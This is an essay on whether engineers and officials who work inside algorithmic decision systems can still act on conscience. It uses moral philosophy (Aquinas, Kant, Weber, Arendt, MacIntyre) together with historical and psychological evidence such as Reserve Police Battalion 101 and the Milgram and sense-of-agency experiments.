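# Conscience and moral judgement among engineers and officers inside algorithmic systems

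## What conscience is and who works inside algorithmic systems

Conscience is a person's own judgement of whether their acts are right or wrong, and the felt demand to act on it. Much of the modern debate about conscience concerns soldiers who refuse to fight and doctors who refuse to perform a procedure. But many people now work inside algorithmic systems, where their work can also harm others. These systems are organisations in which people, rules and software together produce decisions, and the software proposes, ranks or makes them. Engineers build the software, and so decide the outcome of thousands of cases in advance. Officers use the software, and here the term covers anyone who exercises delegated public authority, whether a soldier, a police officer or a civil official such as a benefits caseworker.

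The first question is whether people in these posts can still judge for themselves what is right and act on it. The second is whether a human's approval of what the software proposes preserves moral agency (the capacity to recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for doing so) or hides who is responsible.

Whether staff judge for themselves is a separate question from what an organisation may claim because they signed. The first is about what happens to the staff, and can be answered by looking at them. A careful caseworker may read every file she receives and overrule the software whenever she thinks it wrong, in an office where the software sends her one file in fifty and settles the rest alone. Her conscience is sound, but her employer cannot point to her as a reason to trust the other forty-nine decisions. In another office, a tired clerk may approve everything unread, while the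 director has tested the software, published its error rate and answers for its mistakes by name. Although the clerk has stopped judging, the public knows whom to ask about a mistake.

### Accounts of conscience

Thomas Aquinas, in *Whether conscience be a power*, an article of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, argued that conscience is the act of applying what one knows to an individual case. A person may notice that they have done something, judge that they should or should not do it, or judge afterwards that they did it well or badly. The general principles come from what medieval writers called synderesis, a standing grasp of first principles. Conscience is then something like the conclusion of a short argument, such as "Theft is wrong, taking this would be theft, so I must not take it."

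Such an argument can be mistaken about the moral law or about the facts. Aquinas argues in *Summa Theologiae 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6* that acting against a mistaken conscience is always bad. The will aims at a thing only as reason presents it, so a person who does what they believe is wrong wills it as a wrong, even if the act is in fact good. Obeying a mistaken conscience is excused only if the mistake arose without negligence. Aquinas excuses a man who sleeps with a woman he mistakes for his wife, but not a man who believes that adultery is his duty, because the second man ought to have known better.

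The second man does wrong whether he obeys or disobeys, but Aquinas replied that he can escape this by correcting the error, which was in his power all along. This may be the most useful part of the account for people who work with software they only half understand, because it gives them a duty to find out what they don't know before they decide.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, argued in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726) that conscience has the right to rule a person's other motives. He compared human nature to a state with a constitution. Passions can overpower conscience as an armed faction can overpower a lawful government, but winning does not give either the right to govern. He held that the approval of conscience is enough to oblige a person to take a course, apart from any reward or punishment. He also thought that any plain, honest man who stopped to ask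 whether what he was about to do was right or wrong would answer correctly in almost any circumstance. He allowed that superstition might be an exception, and he treated partiality to oneself as dishonesty. Unlike Butler's plain man, an engineer or a caseworker may not be able to see what they are about to do.

Kant described conscience as awareness of an inner court, in which judgement establishes whether the person did the deed and reason then acquits or condemns. *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797) says that everyone has this court, and that when we say a man has no conscience we mean he pays no heed to it. Kant also denied that conscience can err. He thought a person can be wrong about whether something is a duty, but not about whether they have compared the act with their own practical reason. I suspect much of his apparent contradiction of Aquinas is a dispute about what the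 word "conscience" refers to, since both men locate the error in the understanding and impose a duty to inform it. They still differ on how much guilt attaches to someone who followed their conscience but had neglected to inform it first.

Modern writers tend to tie conscience to integrity, meaning faithfulness to the commitments that make someone who they are. The bioethicist James Childress wrote in 1979 that people who appeal to conscience are trying to preserve their wholeness, which they would lose by submitting to the demands of the state or society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience*, a survey by Alberto Giubilini, sets out this view and compares conscience to an empty box that people can fill with any moral content. Doctors can appeal to conscience both to refuse abortions and to provide them, for example. An appeal to integrity can therefore give an employer a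 reason to respect a refusal without giving a reason to think it correct.

### Why a firm conscience can be wrong

Each of these accounts stresses one feature of conscience, but Coady (2023), in *The Significance and Complexity of Conscience*, argues that no single feature is enough. Reasoned judgement is not enough because we would say that a person who knows an act is wrong but feels nothing about doing it lacks a conscience. Feeling alone leaves out the judgement, to which reasons are always relevant. Social pressure shapes conscience but cannot be the whole of it, since the early opponents of slavery had to overcome what their societies had taught them. Strong conviction is not enough either, because people also hold deep convictions about sports teams and exercise regimes.

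Coady also disputes the "empty box" view of conscience. He would not apply the word "conscience" to the convictions of those who carried out the Nazi extermination of the Jews, however sincere they were, because their idea of the good was so far from anything good. That use of the word is defensible, but the neutral use is more practical for studying people at work. Otherwise, one would have to decide whether an engineer's objection is sound before asking whether she was able to act on it. In the neutral sense, however, a working conscience does not guarantee a good outcome.

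Two fictional characters show how ordinary errors enter a person's conscience. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape slavery is theft from Jim's owner, and his conscience torments him for it. He helps anyway, out of sympathy. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, the policeman Javert hunts the ex-convict Valjean out of duty to the law and never considers that the law might be cruel. When Valjean saves his life, Javert lets him go, then drowns himself for having failed in his duty. Coady traces both errors to mistaken reliance on the standards of the community. He thinks Huck is forming a new conscience but mistakes it for temptation, though he admits this is a puzzling claim about a faculty so close to consciousness. In both stories, the character begins to correct his error when he deals directly with the person he is about to harm. A caseworker who sees only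 a score and a reference number has fewer chances for such direct contact.

A person with what Coady calls a fanaticised conscience fails differently, by treating non-moral matters as moral ones or small wrongs as great ones. Some people judge themselves this way and treat their every oversight as a sin. The fault can also be directed at others, as with a colleague Coady recalls who regularly, and apparently sincerely, denounced departmental decisions he disliked as injustices. Javert does this too when he treats the theft of a loaf of bread as the mark of a supreme villain. So strength of conviction is poor evidence that a conviction is right. But Coady warns against using the label freely, because people once regarded condescending remarks to women at work as harmless, and an early objector would have looked like a fanatic. An engineer who calls a design choice immoral may be exaggerating,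 or may be an early objector to a real wrong, and her colleagues may have no quick way to tell which.

None of this is a reason to ignore conscience. Memory and perception also fail, as Coady points out, but we correct them and keep relying on them.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Disputes about software and blame often turn on a word with several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with the story of a ship's captain who gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship. As captain he was responsible for the safety of everyone on board, which is role responsibility: the duties that come with a post. He insists that the winter storms were responsible for the loss, and there the word means only that they caused it. The doctors find him sane and so responsible for his actions, meaning that he has the capacity to understand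 and control what he does. And he is morally responsible for the deaths, because others can justly blame him for them. (Hart classed moral blame with legal liability, under one heading.)

Suppose that software wrongly stops a family's benefit payments. The software may have caused the loss, as a storm might. The head of the office has the role of making sure payments are correct. The caseworker who pressed "approve" is a sane adult with the capacity to judge. None of these facts settles whom the family can justly blame, or who is answerable, meaning the person they can fittingly ask for reasons. An organisation that announces that "the caseworker is responsible" may be describing the caseworker's job, while the family takes it to mean that the caseworker is to blame.

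### In, on and out of the loop

The same office can arrange its fraud-detection software and staff in several ways. With a human in the loop, the software marks a claim as suspicious, but the payments continue until a caseworker approves stopping them. With a human on the loop, the software stops the payments by itself, and a caseworker watches a list of stopped claims and can restore any of them. With the human out of the loop, the software stops the payments and nobody in the office checks the decision unless the family complains.

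These terms describe who has to act before the money stops. They don't specify what the caseworker knows, how long she has, or what happens to her if she often disagrees. For this reason, some writers ask for "meaningful human control", which means that the system responds to human reasons and its actions can be traced to a person who understands it. Even when humans are out of the loop, someone chose the signs of fraud and set the threshold, and someone else decided that no one needed to check.

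### What a person needs to act on conscience at work

Most analyses of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it. They must know, and be able to consider, the possible consequences. And they must be free to choose. Philosophers often group causal control and freedom together as the control condition, and set the knowledge condition beside it. From these one can work out what a person needs in order to act on conscience in a job:

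1. knowledge of what the act is;
2. a standard of their own to judge it by;
3. the time and the power to do otherwise;
4. a sense that the act is theirs.

If Aquinas is right that conscience applies moral knowledge to a case, the knowledge condition requires people to know both what they are doing and the moral standard that applies to it. Software can keep them from knowing what they are doing without changing their moral standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes American judges who consulted risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the method was proprietary. It also recounts the testimony of an operator of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Nothing suggests that her moral standards were at fault, but the machine produced so many cryptic error messages,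 most of them unrelated to patient safety, that she had come to ignore them, and she failed to notice when it was set to overdose a patient.

Engineers face the same difficulty further in advance. The article describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. Few people had experience with worms then, so whether he was negligent is open to question. Few people would accept that excuse today, because what an engineer ought to know changes as knowledge in the field grows.

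Someone without a standard of their own can check whether a decision followed procedure, but not whether it was right. Javert, the police inspector in *Les Misérables*, had the law but no standard to judge it by. Hannah Arendt thought that an official could reach a similar state just by no longer thinking about what he was doing.

The need for time and power comes from the control condition. The need for time also comes from the requirement that a person be able to consider the consequences. A caseworker with a "reject" button lacks power if her manager reverses her rejections. If her rejections stand but she would lose her job for making them, she has power but can't use it without losing her job.

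The sense that an act is one's own is the most loosely derived item on the list. It is the causal condition as the person who acted sees it. In Kant's court of conscience, judgement must first establish that this person did the deed, and someone who believes that "the system" did it never begins to judge themselves. This item also differs from the conditions for blame, because a person who does not regard an act as theirs may still be fully responsible for it.

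The list is only a way to organise the evidence. Its items overlap, and another writer might reasonably add courage. Huck Finn is a partial counterexample, because he did right by acting against the only standard he recognised as his own. A person can also have all four and still do nothing, because they are afraid or want to keep their salary.

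## Whether holding an office can replace a person's conscience

Officials and soldiers sometimes carry out instructions they think are wrong. Some later say they were afraid or didn't understand what they were doing. Others say they did right, because a person in their post ought to carry out such an instruction whatever they think of it. If the second group is correct, a caseworker or army officer who sets her own judgement aside has not betrayed her conscience, because her conscience should have told her to obey.

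### The case for obedience

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out a superior's order conscientiously, exactly as if he agreed with it. In his view, an official who thinks an order is wrong should object, but carry it out if his superior still insists. Without this self-denial, Weber thought, the apparatus of the state would collapse. He held politicians to the opposite rule. They take sides and fight, and a political leader bears a personal responsibility for his acts that he cannot reject or pass on, so the person who gave the order still answers for it.

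Weber also wanted officials to work "without scorn and bias", and in *Economy and Society* he connected this with calculable rules that apply to everyone alike. Suppose a caseworker thinks the limit on savings for benefit claimants is too harsh, and quietly ignores it. Some families gain, but only because she happened to handle their files. A colleague could also follow his conscience and quietly give unmarried mothers less than the rules allow because he believes they deserve less, though people who praise conscientious officials tend to imagine the first caseworker.

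At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. People disagree about what is right, and will go on disagreeing.
2. Citizens have a claim to decisions that they can predict and that treat like cases alike.
3. They can't have such decisions if each official acts on personal convictions.
4. Officials can object to an order, and the superior who insists on it answers for it in public.
5. So an official whose superior has heard the objection and insisted should carry out the order.

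A fraud score cannot listen to objections or take responsibility for the results. A caseworker who follows one is therefore in the position of Weber's official only if a superior has ordered staff to follow it and will actually do both.

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, held much the same view of soldiers in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). The Strategy Bridge's *Professional Disobedience* quotes him calling loyalty and obedience the highest military virtues. In a passage reproduced in the Boston Review, he argued that an army can do its job only if each level commands the "instantaneous and loyal" obedience of those below. He also wanted to stop a strong army from endangering the state it protects. The law professor Robert Atkinson, in *The Limits of Military Officers' Duty to Obey Civilian Orders* (2015), reduces this part of the argument to the principle that the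 less competent should defer to the more competent. Officers know more about using force and statesmen know more about the ends it should serve, so each should defer where the other knows more. Huntington therefore allowed an officer to disobey when a politician meddles in tactics, as Hitler did when he decided whether battalions should advance or retreat.

Atkinson objects that statesmen often know less than their generals even about the ends of policy. Hitler had legal authority but none of the wisdom that Huntington credited to statesmen. This damages the argument from competence, but an argument from democracy doesn't need wise leaders. Defenders of civilian control say that a government chosen by its citizens has a "right to be wrong". Cohn, Margulies and Robinson (2019), in *What Discord Follows*, argue that officers who overrule elected leaders on policy value their own judgement above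 the votes of everyone outside the army. They associate the belief that officers are the best guardians of the public interest with countries that suffer coups.

Cohn and her colleagues don't think that this settles every case. If an officer has orders to seize a hill and finds the enemy on the next one, most commanders would want her to attack the enemy. Most people also accept that some lawful orders are too immoral to carry out. Turcotte, writing in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, imagines a president who responds to terrorist attacks by telling the army to intern Muslim citizens. He thinks that senior officers can have a moral duty to refuse such an order, but that they almost certainly wouldn't refuse it. Cohn and her colleagues oppose disobedience by officers who merely think a policy is mistaken.

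In *Breaking Ranks* (2010), Andrew Milburn, then a lieutenant colonel in the US Marines, argued that officers should refuse an order, even on a matter of policy, if it is likely to harm the nation, the military or their subordinates and its benefits don't clearly outweigh that harm. His examples include the 2003 decision to disband Iraq's security forces. But officers disagree about harm as much as voters do, and under Milburn's rule the officers, who have the weapons, would make the final decision.

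The democratic argument is therefore strong about who should choose a policy, but weaker when an officer has to decide whether to do a particular harm herself. Citizens have a right to choose their government, but it doesn't obviously follow that they have a right to her help in whatever that government does.

### Arendt on cogs and obedience

Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, and Israel tried him in Jerusalem in 1961. The defence presented him as a small cog in a large machine. Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish political philosopher who had fled the Nazis, reported on the trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963). She examined the cog defence a year later in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*.

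Arendt agreed that anyone who describes how a bureaucracy works has to treat its staff as replaceable parts, and that, in this sense, somebody else could and would have done an official's work if he had refused. But a court tries a person, and the judges want to know whether he did the deed and why. If he says that the system did it and he was only a cog, they can ask why he became a cog or remained one. His being replaceable explains how the killing could have gone on without him, but not why he took part. Arendt let the system count only as a circumstance that may reduce blame, as a court may take account of a thief's poverty.

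Arendt also objected to the word "obedience". She argued that a child who refuses to cooperate becomes helpless, but among adults the leader becomes helpless when the others refuse. An adult who "obeys" a leader is therefore supporting him, and she would have asked Eichmann, "Why did you support?" The Hannah Arendt Center commentary *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014) points out that many readers took Arendt to mean that totalitarian rule had turned people into puppets, and it seems odd to deny that puppets obey. Her denial makes more sense as a claim about responsibility than about psychology, because an official gave the regime help it needed, however automatic his compliance felt to him.

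Weber could accept most of this. Arendt herself wrote that people who obey the law support the constitution, and an official may have excellent reasons to support a democratic state even when it orders something foolish. But he can no longer say that the order had nothing to do with him. He has to defend his continued support, and that gets harder as the orders get worse. Many German officials said they had stayed at their posts to prevent something worse. Arendt answered that the persecution of the Jews had advanced by small steps, and that people had accepted each one, arguing that refusal would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

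### Living with oneself

Arendt thought the few people who refused to take part had asked whether they could live with themselves afterwards. They would not murder, she wrote, because they were unwilling to live together with a murderer, meaning themselves. She did not think they had better principles than the rest, since respectable people with firm principles had been the first to give way, exchanging one set of rules for another about as easily as they might have changed their table manners.

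Arendt thought this requires no great intelligence, but does require a habit of thinking, by which she meant a silent conversation with oneself. *Thinking and Moral Considerations* (1971) develops the idea from Socrates, who said he would rather be at odds with the whole world than with himself. A person who talks things over with herself is in a sense two people, who have to get along. Such thinking produces no list of values, and mostly makes her less sure of the ones she already holds. Arendt thought it matters politically in emergencies, when everybody else goes along without reflection and a person who stops to think stands out by not joining in.

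Milburn found officers using a similar test. He surveyed 20 senior officers at the Marine Corps War College in 2010, and all said they would disobey a lawful order in some circumstances. One said he would disobey if he could not live with obeying, and another said he would when he could no longer look at himself in the mirror.

Arendt thought that Eichmann had no such conversation with himself. He spoke in stock phrases. He told the police that he had lived by Kant's moral teaching, and in court he gave a roughly correct version of Kant's rule that one should act only on principles fit to be laws for everyone. But she argued that in practice he had put Hitler's will where Kant had put reason. The order that struck Eichmann as unlawful was Himmler's, in the autumn of 1944, to end the deportations.

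Two historians have since argued that she misread him. David Cesarani, in *Eichmann: His Life and Crimes* (2004), pointed out that Arendt missed most of Eichmann's testimony. He argued that Eichmann came to see the Jews as an enemy while working for the SS in the 1930s, and then pursued them with energy and initiative. Bettina Stangneth, in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), drew on notes and transcripts from Argentina, where in 1957 Eichmann talked at length with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Eichmann boasted to him that he had done more than take orders, and said that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million of the Jews they had counted. Stangneth concluded that his dull, clerkish manner in the Jerusalem courtroom was largely a performance. An article in the journal SquareTwo suggests that Eichmann avoided the word "loyalty", a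 catchword of the SS, and pleaded obedience because he knew that people can be made to obey.

If the historians are right, Arendt's reply to the cog defence still stands, since a man who brought his own zeal to the work has even less claim to have been a mere part. Her belief that thinking protects people from doing evil is harder to defend, because Eichmann could evidently discuss his deeds for months and live with himself comfortably. Her defenders can answer that he recited an ideology without examining it, and so was not thinking in her sense. But if only those who refuse to take part count as having thought, her claim is true by definition and explains nothing. A more modest version of her claim is probably right, in which asking "Could I live with this?" stops some people but not those who are proud of what they are doing.

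### The official who never asked

In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1999) imagines a railway official, J, who schedules trains and, unlike Eichmann, does not know what they are being used for. Early in his career J is mildly curious about what the trains carry, but his superiors firmly tell him to take no interest and to attend to his own job. He gets into the habit of not knowing, and keeps it when the freight becomes munitions and the passengers are Jews on their way to extermination camps. When people question him later, he says sincerely that he did not know, that it was not for someone in his position to know, and that he did his duty.

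MacIntyre agrees that a role can sometimes require a person to ignore what she knows. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if he is the most arrogant. But a clerk in a lost property office should not hand a gun back to an owner she knows to be dangerously paranoid, although her job is to return lost property. MacIntyre thinks a moral agent must be able to tell such cases apart. J never tried to, because he assumed his only duties were those of his post.

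The best defence of J starts from his upbringing. We can blame him only for falling short of the best standards available to him, and everyone around him believed that the standards of his role were the best ones. MacIntyre takes this defence seriously because he thinks people learn to trust their own moral judgement by having family, friends and colleagues criticise it. Someone who has never had people around him to do this may be unable to question the rules of his job.

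MacIntyre thinks that modern life makes such company scarce. In a study of the American electric power industry in the 1970s, he noticed that executives answered much the same question differently as executives, as parents and as citizens, and seemed unaware of it. They could consider a cut in total power use as consumers or citizens, but not as executives. He calls this compartmentalisation. Each part of life has its own rules about which considerations count, and people laugh at or ignore anyone who brings in a consideration from another part. An engineer who worries at home about how landlords treat poor tenants, but at work discusses only the accuracy of her tenant-screening model, would be a mild case.

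MacIntyre does not excuse people who are divided between their roles. They have to manage the move from one role to another and decide how to perform each. Sooner or later this raises the question of whether to go on performing a role in the same way, and it takes self-discipline to keep stopping one's thoughts at that point. MacIntyre concludes that such people help to create their own division and share responsibility for their ignorance. J is more responsible still, because he had proudly judged for himself that his way of life was the best one and had chosen to stay within the limits of his role, though he never examined that judgement at length. MacIntyre advises always asking what one's own society needs one not to know.

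One difficulty is that J formed his habit when the trains carried commuters and pig iron, and a young clerk who stops asking about pig iron does nothing terrible. His later ignorance is his fault only if he later had reason to ask and chose not to. The historical record suggests that a real scheduler would have had many such reasons. Raul Hilberg, who studied the German railways' part in the deportations, found that they billed the SS for the deportees at one-way passenger fares, with half price for children under ten. Somebody also had to plan the return of the empty trains. Blaming J for not asking brings MacIntyre close to Aquinas, who excused a mistaken conscience only where the mistake did not come from negligence. A caseworker who has no sign that her software is going wrong is in the position of the young J, but she has reason to ask once the same kind of family keeps coming to her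 counter in tears.

### The offer to step out

The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 knew what they were being ordered to do. Christopher Browning reconstructed their actions in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from interrogations that Hamburg prosecutors conducted in the 1960s. The battalion had about 500 men, many of them middle-aged and working-class. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them that they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the Polish village of Józefów. He was visibly upset, and he offered the older men the chance to step out if they did not feel up to it. About a dozen men stepped out. A lieutenant had refused the evening before, and Trapp had given him another task.

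More men dropped out once the shooting started. Some asked their sergeants to release them, and others hid or missed on purpose. Browning estimated that between 10 and 20 per cent of those in the firing squads got out of the shooting. The rest went on until they had killed about 1,500 people. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and had put some 45,000 more on trains to the extermination camp at Treblinka. Those who refused suffered insults and unpleasant duties, but nothing worse. Browning added that no defendant in decades of postwar trials had documented a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

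Browning put most weight on conformity. A man who stepped out left an ugly job to his comrades and looked like a coward. Many who stepped out said they were too weak to shoot, which avoided criticizing the men who stayed. Browning also drew on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority. Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), but argued that the men killed because they shared a German hatred of Jews so extreme that they thought the killing was right. He pointed to their cruelty and to the photographs they took as souvenirs. He refused to believe their claims of reluctance unless other evidence supported them, since they had every reason to lie to a prosecutor. Browning replied that anyone who throws out most of the testimony about reluctance is bound to find eager killers. He also noted that the battalion included some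 men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in Germany and, on the thin evidence available, seem to have behaved much like the others.

On Goldhagen's account, the men obeyed a corrupted conscience, while on Browning's, many of them did something that sickened them because the others were doing it. Browning's account fits the range of behaviour better, since Goldhagen's does not easily explain the men who wept or slipped away, though hatred surely made the killing easier for many. On either account, the men knew what the act was and could have refused, but they had only minutes to decide, in front of their comrades. Telling staff that they may always decline a task gives them a real option, but Józefów is a reason not to expect many of them to use it.

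### When the law forbids obedience

After the Second World War, international law rejected obedience as a complete excuse. The United Nations' International Law Commission formulated the Nuremberg Principles in 1950. Under Principle IV, a person who acts on an order from a government or a superior is still responsible under international law, provided that a moral choice was in fact possible. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal had already allowed judges to give a lighter sentence to a defendant who had followed orders.

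Many legal systems use a test that is more lenient toward subordinates. A soldier may usually rely on an order, but must refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. An Israeli military court gave the best-known statement of the test when it tried border policemen for shooting villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956. The villagers were coming home from work after a curfew they had not heard about. The court held that the unlawfulness of such an order should fly above it like a black flag. The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, combines the two approaches. For war crimes, it excuses a subordinate who had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, provided the order was not manifestly unlawful. It treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

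Arendt argued that the "black flag" test for manifestly unlawful orders works where criminal orders stand out as exceptions, but in Nazi Germany the decent orders were the exceptions. Judges who punished men for obeying the law of such a state expected them to have judged right and wrong for themselves, against the law and everyone around them. She doubted that most people can do this. But a legal system that punishes them for failing cannot also treat an office as a replacement for its holder's conscience.

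The test has a different limit in a constitutional state, where few orders fail it. An order is not "palpably illegal" when both sides have a plausible legal argument, according to an article in War on the Rocks. When an American lieutenant refused to go to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the war was illegal, the military court would not let him argue the point. More recently, according to a column in HeraldNet, American service members have asked themselves what they would do if ordered to attack boats suspected of carrying drugs. Lawyers can disagree about those orders too. An instruction to accept a program's proposals will look even more ordinary. Its harm may show only in an error rate that the caseworker has never seen, so she could not tell from the instruction itself that she should refuse it.

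## How distance and delegation weaken the sense of responsibility

A caseworker who stops a family's benefit by clicking "approve" may know that the family will have less to eat and still feel little about it. Moral distance is separation from the people one's act affects that weakens the sense of responsibility for them. The separation can be in space, time, knowledge or number of steps. Delegation adds a step by passing part of the act to another person or a machine.

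Suppose the caseworker had to visit the family and take the money from their kitchen table. She would see their reaction and have little doubt that the act was hers. If she stops the payment from her office instead, she knows what will happen to them but sees nothing that makes it vivid. If software picks out the family, she can tell herself that she did not choose them. Her manager counts the files she closes each day, so her attention moves from the family to closing files correctly. She never hears what happened to them, so nothing prompts her to reconsider before opening the next file.

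At each stage the officer feels less responsible, though she may be just as much to blame. Distance can also help her treat claimants alike, as Weber wanted officials to do.

### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, varied several of these circumstances in 1961 and 1962. He recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer acted as a "teacher" and tested a "learner" on pairs of words. The learner secretly worked for Milgram. For every mistake, the teacher had to press a switch to give the learner a shock, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. The shocks were fake, but in most versions the teacher heard screams from the next room. If he hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. Milgram counted a teacher as obedient if he reached 450 volts.

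*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) takes the counts for each condition from Milgram's records at Yale. The conditions below are numbered in the order he ran them, and the numbers differ from those in his 1974 book.

| Condition | Arrangement | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Baseline, with the learner audible in the next room | 25 of 40 |
| 3 | The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
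| 4 | The teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| 7 | Two fellow teachers, both actors, refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| 13 | A fellow teacher, an actor, presses the switch while the participant reads out the words | 37 of 40 |
| 14 | The teacher chooses the level of each shock himself | 1 of 40 |
| 18 | The experimenter leaves and the teacher carries on alone | 9 of 40 |

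Condition 13 most closely resembles work inside an algorithmic system. The participant did a necessary, harmless-looking job while somebody else delivered the shock, and all but three participants continued to the end. But the participant also had cooperative colleagues beside him, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the extra step. In condition 9, where two actors urged the participant to obey but he pressed the switch himself, 29 of 40 reached 450 volts. Company may therefore explain part of the rise from the baseline, but probably not all of it. A participant in condition 13 might also have thought that the man at the switch would carry on without him, the cog's excuse that Arendt rejected.

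In Milgram's experiments, people were more likely to continue giving shocks when the learner was farther away, but less likely once the experimenter had left the room. Condition 14 suggests that hardly anyone wanted to hurt the learner for its own sake. A remote caseworker is far from the claimants but close to her manager, whose targets are on her screen all day.

The two rebels in condition 7 reduced obedience more than putting the learner in the room did. One rebel may not be enough to reduce it. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text on psychology, describes a more recent partial replication in which participants who had seen one person refuse obeyed as often as those who had seen nobody refuse.

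In the 21 conditions of Milgram's obedience experiments that Haslam and colleagues could compare, 323 of 740 participants (43.6 per cent) continued to the maximum shock, so most stopped before the end. The famous figure of about 65 per cent comes from only a few versions.

### Why some of them went on

Milgram argued that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they come to see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes and judge themselves by how well they do the job. They still have a conscience, but they no longer apply it to what the authority has told them to do.

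Milgram's participants sweated, laughed nervously and argued, which is hard to reconcile with his theory that they had handed over responsibility. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* adds that Milgram had no independent evidence that they felt responsibility shift, and that his theory could not explain why others in the same situation refused.

Alexander Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, propose "engaged followership" instead. (Nick Haslam, who compiled the counts, is a different person.) On their account, people continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed the research was worthwhile. One man wrote afterwards that he was happy to have been of service. Participants tended to go along when the experimenter said the experiment required them to continue, but they typically refused when he gave the most direct order,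 that they had no other choice.

The rival explanations would call for different remedies in an office. If caseworkers enter an agentic state, reminding them that the decision is theirs might help. If they are engaged followers, they may already believe the decision is theirs and be proud of protecting public money from fraud, so they would need to hear that the system is harming innocent families.

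Some of the data also fit poorly with engaged followership. Haslam and Reicher point out that obedience fell when Milgram moved from Yale to commercial premises, as expected if participants identified with prestigious science. But when Nick Haslam and his colleagues analysed all the conditions together, they found no reliable effect of the setting. They also warn that many participants may have doubted that the shocks were real, and that the experimenter often went beyond his script.

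Recordings of the sessions have since complicated both accounts. David Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University, listened to 140 of them and heard almost no bullying. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the experimenter's occasional arguments failed badly and tended to make people leave at once. Kaposi's *‘Please continue’* suggests that people stayed because of that small polite phrase, which they did not recognise as pressure.

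In 2026 Kaposi and David Sumeghy published a further study of the tapes to find out whether obedient participants had followed the rules of the memory test (PsyPost, 2026). Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, reports that the researchers coded 136 sessions from four conditions, and that the people who kept giving shocks had stopped following the full procedure. If so, they were serving neither the experimenter nor science well, since shocks without a proper memory test would reveal nothing about memory. They may have been rushing to finish an unpleasant task. A caseworker who clicks through files to reach the end of her shift might be doing much the same, without deferring to anyone or believing in the work.

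### Measuring the sense that an act is one's own

Milgram inferred what people felt from what they did and said. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) looked for a measure that people couldn't easily distort to excuse themselves. When someone chooses to press a key and a tone follows, the time between the two seems shorter than it does when the movement is involuntary. The researchers therefore treated a longer estimate of that time as a sign that a person felt less like the author of the act.

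Volunteers worked in pairs and took turns as agent and victim, so they knew what the harm felt like. On each trial the agent pressed one of two keys. One key earned the agent a little extra but took money from the victim or gave them a real, painful shock. The other key did no harm. In one condition the agent chose freely, and in the other the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press.

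Agents judged the gap between their act and the tone that followed to be 437 milliseconds on average under orders and 370 when they chose freely. In a second experiment the figures were 424.5 and 366. Agents in that experiment rated their own responsibility at 35 per cent under orders and 87 per cent when free. Their brains responded less strongly to the tone after an ordered act, which the researchers took to mean that orders reduce the processing of an act's results.

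The change in the estimates did not depend on whether a trial ended in harm. Being told what to do seems to weaken the connection between a person and any act, even a harmless one. The ratings are harder to interpret, because someone acting on orders may correctly believe that whoever gave the orders is partly responsible. The 35 per cent rating is also well above zero, which suggests that people still felt some responsibility.

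*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) reports that when one volunteer commanded another, the sense of agency fell in both, even though the one giving orders might have been expected to feel more responsible. If that holds in organisations, a director and a caseworker can each feel that a decision belongs mostly to the other.

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, repeated the shock task with Belgian soldiers and trainee officers. The first study compared 38 cadets near the start of their training with 39 civilian students. As usual, the civilians had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. The cadets showed no such difference, because even their free choices felt less like their own. A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of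 officer training and 27 privates who had served for a similar time. The senior cadets' sense of agency over their free choices resembled that of civilians, but the privates' did not.

The researchers suggest that training people to answer for their decisions can restore a sense of agency that military life reduces, but the evidence is thin. They tested different people at each career stage instead of following the same people over time. The senior cadets also had more education than the privates, and their estimates for free choices did not differ reliably from the junior cadets'. Under orders, the groups' estimates did not differ reliably, though the senior cadets' brains responded more strongly to the tone. Hardly anyone disobeyed, so the study can't show whether a stronger sense of agency helps a person refuse an order. A later brain-imaging study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial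 disobedience*, reports that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even for a good purpose.

### Taking orders from a machine and giving orders to one

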